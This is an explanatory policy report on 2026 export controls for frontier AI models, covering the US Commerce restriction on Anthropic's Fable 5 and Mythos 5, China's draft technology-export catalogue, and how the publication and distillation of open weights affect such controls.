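Jurisdiction was straightforward because Anthropic is an American company and the EAR cover items of US origin. The difficulty was that Commerce also had to show that the models were something it could control and that letting a person use them counted as an export.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for existing law, because the files are the technology itself. BIS had classified them as technology in 2025. ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for weights, remained in the regulations until November 2026, although the Harvard Law Review essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025 and that Commerce was therefore unlikely to rely on the list. If training Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took more than 10^26 operations, their weights formally already needed a licence. Commerce would still have had trouble invoking a rule it had refused to enforce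 for a year, and the rule would not have restricted customers.

The main objection to calling this an export is that the weights stay on the provider's servers. A person in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives text but none of the weights.

Another problem, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), is that the 2018 export control law defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which these models were necessary. He also named the models rather than their weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the firm traces the word to 1996 or earlier, so it could not have been written with today's chatbots in mind.

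Commerce could reply that naming the model was enough, because a model consists of its weights, architecture and code. This reasonably identifies the item, but it does not explain how the person in Toronto received it. It supports the letter only for foreign employees with direct access to the weights and for copies sent abroad. Commerce dropped the restriction on employees' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, perhaps because such a restriction can shut out the researchers needed to fix a flaw, as Rozenshtein had warned.

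### The model's answers as the controlled technology

A user does receive the model's answers. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to break into a power company's computers, the explanation might be information necessary for using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If so, sending it to Toronto would be an export, and showing it to a Canadian in Boston would be a deemed export.

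But most answers are nothing like this. An engineer who knows how to build a missile needs a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague, but not to talk to him about other things. By the same reasoning, Anthropic might need a licence for certain answers but not for a translation or a recipe. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that Lutnick mentioned neither outputs nor the controlled items they might help with, that the dangerous answers did not exist yet, and that BIS does not regard potential access to technology as a release.

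The best reply is that Commerce had to block the whole model as a precaution, since no one could be sure of blocking only the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein observes that this argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. If the safeguards worked as well as Anthropic reported, the argument would justify a better filter and perhaps a licence for specific kinds of help, but not cutting off a Canadian law firm that uses the model to summarise contracts.

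### Access as a release

Commerce relied most on the idea that using a model is a way of receiving it. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and Lutnick's letter applied the rule to "release of the model". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that, on this reading, an export could occur with both the model and the user in the United States, and access to a capability would count as much as access to technical knowledge.

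BIS's own definitions, however, suggest that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is not an export. When BIS revised them in 2016, it explained that a foreigner who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

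According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had also taken the position that a company could run software on a US server and let foreigners use it from abroad without exporting anything, provided they could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. A hosted model fits this description closely. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that they were still on the agency's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

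The rule on object code creates a further difficulty for Commerce. Programmers write readable source code, which software turns into object code that computers run but people can hardly read. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, so a company in California can give an Indian engineer there a complete working program in that form. This holds even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. If giving the engineer a working copy is not a release, it is hard to see how letting the engineer run the program on the company's own server could be one.

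The comparison has limits. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so sending object code abroad is still an export. BIS also classified weights as technology rather than software, so an engineer who receives the weights cannot rely on the exclusion. Neither point gives Commerce much basis for treating ordinary users' access as an export, since those users receive no object code or weights.

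Commerce might respond that access gradually gives the technology away, because customers can use a model's answers to train an imitation of it (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay replies that BIS accepts the same kind of risk with object code.

A stronger answer is that BIS wrote its opinions about ordinary software and computing power, which do not supply users with new technical knowledge on request. A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in American software may not care whether it holds the weights, as long as it can use the model. This is a good reason to change the policy, and agencies can change their interpretations. But Commerce did not give this explanation, and it announced its new position in a private letter to one company. Commerce would also have to amend the EAR to remove the object-code exclusion, because the exclusion is part of the regulatory text.

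### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 law and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

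These powers help Commerce argue that it could restrict an unlisted technology at short notice, but they do not help it show that hosted access is an export, because a licence requirement for exports applies only if there is an export.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice that the same section of the law requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had held no interagency review and did not need one, because "is informed" letters do not go through the process for licence applications. That does not quite answer the question, which was about identifying the technology. Commerce could have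 argued that an interim control is useful only if Commerce can impose it before a full review is complete. That argument is plausible, but the law's wording may not allow it.

The scope of the letter is harder to defend. It covered every foreigner, although the rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly points out that Commerce had usually aimed such letters at sales to specific customers.

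The Commerce Department could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada under a false name. But the officer could also pose as an American, so this risk is a reason to look closely at users everywhere. It does not show that every Canadian should need a licence.

Commerce had alternatives. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have used ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish technical criteria for all developers. That would have addressed the complaint that Anthropic was singled out, but not the objection that access is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the Treasury Department's sanctions, which already prohibit certain cloud services to Russia. These sanctions show that the United States can restrict a hosted service when it has a law that covers services. But the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which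 may include a model's answers.

### The Legion LegalTech case

Only a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. The legal technology company, which has employees in Canada, filed its suit in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform. The company claimed that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the directive and, according to Mealey's' *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026), to restore its access during the case.

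Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law, and that neither that law nor the EAR's definition of an export makes access to a hosted model a release. The government's obvious defence against part of the claim was that Commerce had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, so the company's own decision had caused some of the harm. Legion could answer that Anthropic had no other lawful way to comply that evening, and that the letter directly covered any of Legion's Canadian staff who were not US citizens or permanent residents.

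Legion got its access back eight days after it sued. Courts usually do not rule on a dispute that has ended, although Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to start it again. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided the central question in the case.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce regulate remote access as a separate category alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed it on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's record of the bill. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. The Senate does not appear to have passed either bill by December 2026.

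The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from a location other than the item's. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A French student in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia would meet the first part, although nothing crosses a border. The definition does not mention AI models, but "item" is a broad term in export law and would include weights.

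The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, though prosecutors would still have to prove the same state of mind as before to get a criminal conviction. A provider that made no effort to identify its users might therefore face civil penalties.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also write bills to remove doubts about powers an agency may already have. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), one of the Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 law "does not explicitly address" remote access. BIS's opinions on cloud services are better evidence of what the law meant before June 2026.

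BIS restricted remote access to chips without waiting for the bill. Its November 2026 rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips, so BIS did not have to call the customers' access an export. It could write a similar rule for weights, requiring a licence to copy a model to a foreign data centre unless the operator screens its users. But BIS could not attach that condition to a model that stays on a server in Virginia, because there would be no shipment to license.

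### What the provider has to know about its users

Under the June letter, delivering the service required a licence. This gave Commerce far more reach than a control based on where the weights are stored, because Commerce could stop a person in any country from using a model that never left the United States. But it also meant Anthropic had to know who each user was.

Many online services use a request's internet address to block users by country. An address shows roughly where a device is but not the user's citizenship, and the letter depended on both. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had blocked only foreign addresses.

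| User | Did the letter require a licence? | Would blocking foreign addresses have stopped the user? |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto | Yes | Yes, unless the user disguised the address |
| A French student in Boston without US permanent residence | Yes | No |
| A French citizen in Boston with US permanent residence | No | No |
| A US citizen travelling in France | Unclear, because the letter also covered sending the model abroad | Yes |
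| A person in France using a Boston company's app that runs on Fable 5 | Probably, if use of the app counts as access to the model | No, because the request reaches Anthropic from the Boston company |

The letter's test was simpler than an ordinary deemed-export rule because Anthropic needed to know only whether each user was foreign, not which country they came from. Even so, Anthropic could not identify its foreign users in one evening.

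Anthropic's business customers would have faced the same problem with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* raises the possibility of global law firms deciding which tools each lawyer may use based on citizenship.

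With more time, a provider could ask for passports, as many banks do. Checking hundreds of millions of people would be expensive, and the provider would have to store a lot of sensitive information. The checks would also be least effective against the users Lutnick feared most, because an intelligence service can borrow or forge an identity more easily than an ordinary customer can. Checks could still make it harder to open many accounts at once.

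Lutnick's June 26 letter avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality. This was practical for Mythos 5 because its customers were few and well known. Commerce found no similar compromise for Fable 5, which stayed unavailable to both Americans and foreigners until July 1.

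## How does China's 2026 draft decide whether a model has been exported?

Under the Chinese draft, a company exports a model when restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in Brazil is therefore an export, but answering the same customer's questions from servers in Shanghai is not. The draft is close to the American approach of January 2025, but the US letter of June 2026 treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export.

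China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on October 16, 2026, as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Its proposed list of technologies is not yet binding, but its requirement to register exports of those technologies took effect the same day.

### The draft list and the registration duty

The ministries want to add 40 technologies to China's existing catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies. Of these, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. AI accounts for 23 of the 40, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, and the restricted list is much longer than the prohibited one. The public could comment on the proposal until November 15.

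*AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad, distinguishes the catalogue from China's separate export controls on goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The two systems overlap only in part, so a company whose model is not in the catalogue still has to check the other one.

The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology in the draft, a company has to register if it is doing one of the following:

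- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property
- licensing technology inside China for use abroad
- changing the owner or actual controller of technology inside China to a foreign one
- anything else for which the ministry has told it to register.

The company states its own name and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. Exports begun but not finished by October 16 also count, so a developer that signed a licence with a foreign customer in August and still had a delivery to make had to register.

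The announcement requires exporters to register, but it does not mention an approval or a waiting period. The ministry's spokesperson (商务部, 2026) said the purpose is to learn how much demand there is for such exports, manage them better and guard against risks. The duty to register covers everything in the draft, including technologies the ministries intend to prohibit. For now, a company seems to need only a registration under this announcement to export one of those technologies, although other Chinese laws may stop it.

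### Which models the draft would restrict

Under the annex to the announcement, large-model technology is restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in ECCN 4E091. The parameter test can cover models that the compute test would miss, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, a model with two trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them at a time and train on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, training takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold, but the Chinese draft would still restrict the model because of its size. A model that uses all of its 1.5 trillion parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens is under the size limit, but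 the draft would restrict it because training takes just over 10^26 operations.

The ranking test differs from both because a model can leave the top ten when a competitor releases something better, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A developer planning a sale abroad might therefore need a licence in March but not in June. But the ranking test keeps up with progress, whereas a fixed parameter threshold covers more and more ordinary models as the technology improves. The ministry says it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which would fix the problem with a fixed threshold if it does so often enough.

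Training data can also bring a model under the draft. Chinese law grades data by how much harm their misuse could do to the country. "Core" data are the most sensitive grade, and "important" data rank below them. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese financial news site, the prohibited technologies include large models that provide services after training on China's core data. This wording sets no minimum size, so a fairly small model could be prohibited. The annex has a separate rule for models trained on important data. These models appear to need a licence instead, since accounts of the outright prohibitions mention only core data.

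Some entries cover systems based on what they do. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's Mythos 5 might therefore need a licence even if it met none of the three general tests.

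The ministry presents the AI controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who also mention stopping the outflow of core technologies. That second aim better explains the ranking test, because a place in the top ten shows that a model is commercially valuable but is only indirect evidence that it is dangerous.

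### How many Chinese models qualify

Nobody appears to have published a full count of the models that would qualify. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names two with more than two trillion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, and notes that the draft names none. Other models may qualify through their training compute or ranking.

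Fewer models would need a licence than meet a test, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the world's largest open model in July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2026). It is well over the limit, but the draft would not restrict the version Moonshot has already published. LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan has also published, is under the limit with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026).

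The draft would therefore mostly affect closed models and future releases.

### Applying the test

The central test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The spokesperson set out this test in answer to a question about the different ways Chinese companies offer models abroad, then applied it to several arrangements, though not always strictly.

*Local deployment abroad* is an export. If a Chinese developer installs a restricted model in a bank's data centre in São Paulo, the weights leave China and the developer needs a licence. The announcement and the spokesperson's answers do not explain how the ministry would decide on an application.

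Putting a model on *a Chinese company's own cloud abroad* is also an export, but the company can get an automatic licence. The ministry wants companies to usually be able to export as soon as they file. It considers the risk easier to control when the company keeps the servers.

The position is less clear when a Chinese company rents its servers, as many do in Southeast Asia. The spokesperson referred in one answer to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, and in another to "own cloud" and similar situations where the risk is relatively controllable. A rack rented from a Malaysian operator does not fit the first description and may or may not fit the second. Renting matters because the operator's staff might be able to access the weights.

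The control on large-model technology does not cover *hosted access*, whether customers use an API, a website, an app or a subscription service. This follows from the central test as long as the servers are in China. If a developer copies the model to a server in Singapore to give users in Jakarta faster answers, the copying is an export, though customers' use of the model is not.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) observes that the exemption could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The exemption does less to address the ministry's concern about misuse, because a criminal who can't download a model may still use it to look for software flaws. The developer can at least close that person's account, as BIS argued in 2025. But the spokesperson offered the exemption only for "restricted" models, so it may not apply to a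 model trained on core data, whose export the draft would prohibit.

*On-device versions* are also outside the control, provided they are "lightweight". This departs from the ministry's own test, because a phone that runs a model without an internet connection contains the weights, and they leave China when someone carries or ships the phone out. One possible justification is that a version small enough for a phone is much weaker than the original model. The spokesperson did not say how small a version has to be, so a developer could try to describe a slightly compressed model on a powerful office computer as a lightweight on-device version.

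The draft does not cover technology that a developer has already published, but it would treat the first *open-source release* of a restricted model as an export under an automatic licence. Caixin (财新网, 2026), a Chinese business news outlet, draws the same distinction between past and future releases. The licence procedure would probably stop few releases, but the ministry would learn of each one in time to intervene.

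This is milder than some options the ministry had considered. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* reports that in July the ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' ability to download weights while still letting them use the models as a service. AsiaOne describes talks about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The draft imposes neither limit on ordinary restricted models, and the ministry says it took the main companies' views into account.

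In the meantime, the registration duty fits open releases badly. An open-source licence lets people abroad use technology from inside China, so a developer probably has to register before publishing a restricted model under one. But the form has fields for a recipient and a destination, and a developer that publishes weights for the whole world has no particular recipient.

*A change to foreign ownership* can count as an export even if no weights move. Suppose an American company buys a developer in Shenzhen and leaves its staff and servers where they are. The technology stays in China, but its actual controller is now foreign, so the seller has to register. This makes sense if the concern is control, since the new owner could order a copy of the weights or decide what the developer trains next.

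A dispute earlier in 2026 suggests that China takes this kind of transfer seriously. Caixin reported in April that China's economic planning agency had required Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. The agency is not one of the two ministries responsible for the draft, so China has more than one way to stop such a sale. Liu and colleagues see a wider trend of Chinese regulators looking beyond a deal's formal structure and changes of ownership.

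| Arrangement for a restricted model | Do the weights leave China? | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Yes | Licence needed |
| Copied to the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic licence available |
| Copied to servers rented from a foreign operator | Yes | Licence needed; unclear whether it is automatic |
| Used through an API from servers in China | No | Outside the control |
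| Sold abroad as a lightweight version on a phone | Yes, in reduced form | Outside the control |
| Published for the first time | Yes | Automatic licence |
| Left in China when a foreign company buys the developer | No | Registration needed now; later treatment unclear |

### A model trained and kept abroad

Suppose a Chinese company trains a restricted model in Malaysia, stores it there and sells it to a customer in Indonesia. On a literal reading of the central test, the company has not exported the weights, because they never moved from inside China to outside it.

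The company could still have exported technology earlier. Its engineers in Beijing may have designed the model and written the training code, then sent the design and code to Malaysia. If these count as restricted large-model technology, sending them was an export. The spokesperson listed joint research that uses foreign resources among the cases that qualify for an automatic licence. This suggests that the ministry expects technology to leave China during such projects, but it does not show that the ministry claims jurisdiction over the resulting model.

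The announcement leaves open whether a model trained and kept abroad is covered. Two of the registration triggers refer to "technology inside China" (境内技术), which would normally exclude weights trained and kept in Malaysia. The first trigger, a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, has no such limit. A Beijing company might therefore have to register if it sold the rights to its Malaysian model to an Indonesian buyer, but might not have to if it licensed the model to the same buyer. The ministry could also require registration case by case, since the last trigger lets it demand registration by notice.

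The draft has no counterpart to the US foreign direct product rule for weights. The omission looks deliberate, or at least informed, because in October 2025 China wrote a similar rule for products containing its rare earths and suspended it a month later. Without such a rule, China has no obvious claim under this draft to a model that a French company trains in France with Chinese software.

However, if the company brings the Malaysian weights to Shanghai for further training, sending the improved version back is an export. The same applies to foreign companies. An American developer that trained a restricted model at a laboratory in Shanghai would need a licence to take it home to California. It might not get an automatic licence, because the ministry describes these as a convenience for computing centres that Chinese companies run.

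A Chinese developer that wants to avoid the control therefore has a reason to train abroad from the start. The US chip rule of November 2026 makes this harder by limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. If developers train in China as a result, the Chinese test clearly applies to their weights.

### The draft and ECCN 4E091

The two controls agree on hosted access and differ most on models trained abroad.

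| | ECCN 4E091 (United States) | Announcement No. 48 (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Removed, after BIS had never enforced it | Draft list; registration duty in force |
| Main test for a model | At least 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank |
| Role of training data | Counted only when another model had generated them | Core data lead to a prohibition; a separate rule covers important data |
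| Open weights | Exempt | Outside if already public; automatic licence for a new release |
| The developer's own data centre abroad | No licence in most of the world, on security conditions | Automatic licence |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | Outside the control for restricted models |
| Weights trained abroad | Covered if listed chips had produced them | Not addressed |
| Favoured recipients | Companies from 18 partner countries and the United States | More help for capacity-building exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |

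The Chinese draft doesn't rank countries as the American rule did, and the ministry says it isn't aimed at any particular country or company. But the last row shows that the draft would not treat all destinations alike. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and the spokesperson promised to make exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making more convenient for its members.

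Unlike the American rule, the Chinese announcement sets no security conditions for weights a company keeps in its own cloud abroad, although the ministry could attach some when it issues licences. This gap is a weakness if theft is the main danger, because a Chinese-owned data centre in Jakarta can be as poorly guarded as any other.

The ministries do not appear to have published a final list since the comment period ended on November 15, so the registration duty continues and the thresholds could still change.

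### Other countries' lists

If China adopts the draft, it would probably be the only major AI power with a standing control on a whole class of models. The United States has removed ECCN 4E091, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan do not appear to list model weights. Neither does the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, not including China, that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. Wassenaar is unlikely to add an entry on AI because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The EU, the UK and Japan could list weights on their own, as they have done with items such as quantum computers. Their governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect certain military uses or a link to weapons of mass destruction.

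## Can a control on weights survive publication and distillation?

A control on closed weights can delay the spread of a model's abilities, but in late 2026 the delay was probably only three to seven months. After that, anyone could download an open model that was about as good. Companies can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, without obtaining its weights. A licence requirement for exporting the closed weights does not stop distillation or the release of comparable open models.

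The US government could try to restrict the publication of weights, as it did with encryption software in the 1990s. Much of that software still spread abroad, and the lawsuits over the control left doubts about whether the government may require a licence to publish weights.

### Why published weights are outside US export rules

The EAR exclude technology and software that the public can obtain and freely share. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which sets out this exclusion, gives examples such as subscriptions open to any buyer and libraries open to the public. Developers usually publish weights by posting them on a website. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Publicly Available Information*, lists unrestricted public websites among the channels that may qualify.

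Whether an open-weight model qualifies depends on the developer's licence, although *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that every such model qualifies automatically. The test concerns sharing, so a licence that forbids users to give the files to anyone else probably fails, even if anyone can download them. A licence that forbids certain uses of the model may still pass.

The EAR does not cover published weights, so BIS cannot send an "is informed" letter about them, as it can for closed weights that are off the control list. But if an American company privately fine-tunes a published model, the new weights are unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR.

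The exclusion has two exceptions. One covers some encryption software. The other, added in 2020, covers files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. Those files stay under export control even after someone posts them online. BIS could add a third exception for weights, which would require American laboratories to get a licence before publishing an advanced model. It would not affect models that Chinese companies train and publish in China unless BIS also revived its foreign direct product rule for weights.

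### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open model. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until individual open models reached earlier closed models' scores.

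Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity, which matters more for export policy: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry (2026).

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
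| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

A gap of a few months can be a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months, so the gap would close if both trends continued. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

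AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

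It is less clear whether the cybersecurity gap is still shrinking. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting browser flaws. Lee and Barry's October figure is also at the upper end of AISI's range.

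All of these estimates exclude models that laboratories have not released or shown to testers. The best closed weights, which a foreign government would most want to steal, may therefore be further ahead than estimated.

Suppose a US laboratory finishes a model in January, and an export control keeps the weights out of every hostile country. If open models trail closed ones by six months, those countries can download an equivalent in July. The control then no longer protects that model, although it may protect its successor. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The delay is therefore most useful if defenders act during it, for example by repairing software that the model can break into.

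### What governments can control after release

Once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer withdraw them, monitor their use or close a user's account. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts this loss of control but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious thing to control after weights are published, because publication does not give anyone the hardware to run a model. As with stolen weights, though, chip controls can limit a national service much more than they can limit a team of hackers. They can also slow the training of the next open model.

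Another possible chokepoint is the period before release, when a single developer has the only copies. China's draft applies a control then by treating a first open release as an export under an automatic licence. The United States has no equivalent but could create one by narrowing the exclusion for published material.

A ban on open weights would go further. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on.

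A ban could forbid American developers to publish model weights, or forbid Americans to use foreign open models. The first would be fairly easy to enforce, because few companies can train an advanced model and the government knows who they are. The second would restrict imports rather than exports. The government could stop large companies and cloud providers from offering Kimi K3, but it would struggle to find a copy on someone's own computer.

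According to an article in Tech Policy Press, safety reviews are pointless unless the government can ban models that fail them. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted in the article, makes the usual objection that a ban would bind law-abiding American companies while bad actors abroad downloaded the files anyway. The article compares his objection to an argument against gun control. The comparison has some merit, since a law can reduce harm without stopping everyone, but it is weaker for foreign intelligence services, which a US ban on use would hardly affect.

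Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the US market depend on tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. The tests would apply to all models, open or closed, wherever they were trained. They would protect American customers from an unsafe product but would not keep the weights from an attacker abroad.

The sovereignty question is hardest for countries that cannot train advanced models. They can run an open model on their own servers, where nobody else can switch it off. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 showed that they cannot count on keeping access to a hosted model. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing open models, these countries would have more reason to choose Chinese ones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares Chinese open models to the subsidised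 equipment that China used to build telecoms networks abroad.

In July 2026 a ban on open models seemed possible. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict them. But the White House supported open weights the same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), and Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The White House criticized distillation instead.

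### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to produce the rest. If the teacher is a hosted model, the developer needs only an account to query it. The teacher's weights stay where they are, so even a perfectly enforced control on weights would not prevent distillation.

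Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April a US House committee approved a bill to list and sanction companies that do this. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable.

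On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. An article in War on the Rocks makes this distinction and notes that US computer fraud and wire fraud laws already cover such deception.

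Nobody appears to have measured how much distillation has narrowed the gap between US and Chinese models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A rough calculation supports the second view. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they added up to 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 30 trillion on which a large model might train. That is far too little to replace pre-training. It could still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use smaller amounts of carefully chosen data. (It would also have been far below the ten percent at which the 2025 rule began to count a teacher model's operations towards the threshold.)

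The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, the public had less than three weeks of access to the model before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. That was long enough for Fable 5's outputs to improve K3's final training, but hardly long enough for them to account for most of K3's abilities.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper that favours government action, also acknowledges technical doubts about distillation. A teacher's answers do not always improve the student, and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than its American rivals. This may be because a student can learn only from answers the teacher gives, and American developers block many requests for help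 with cyberattacks. If so, safeguards on hosted models also limit what competitors can copy.

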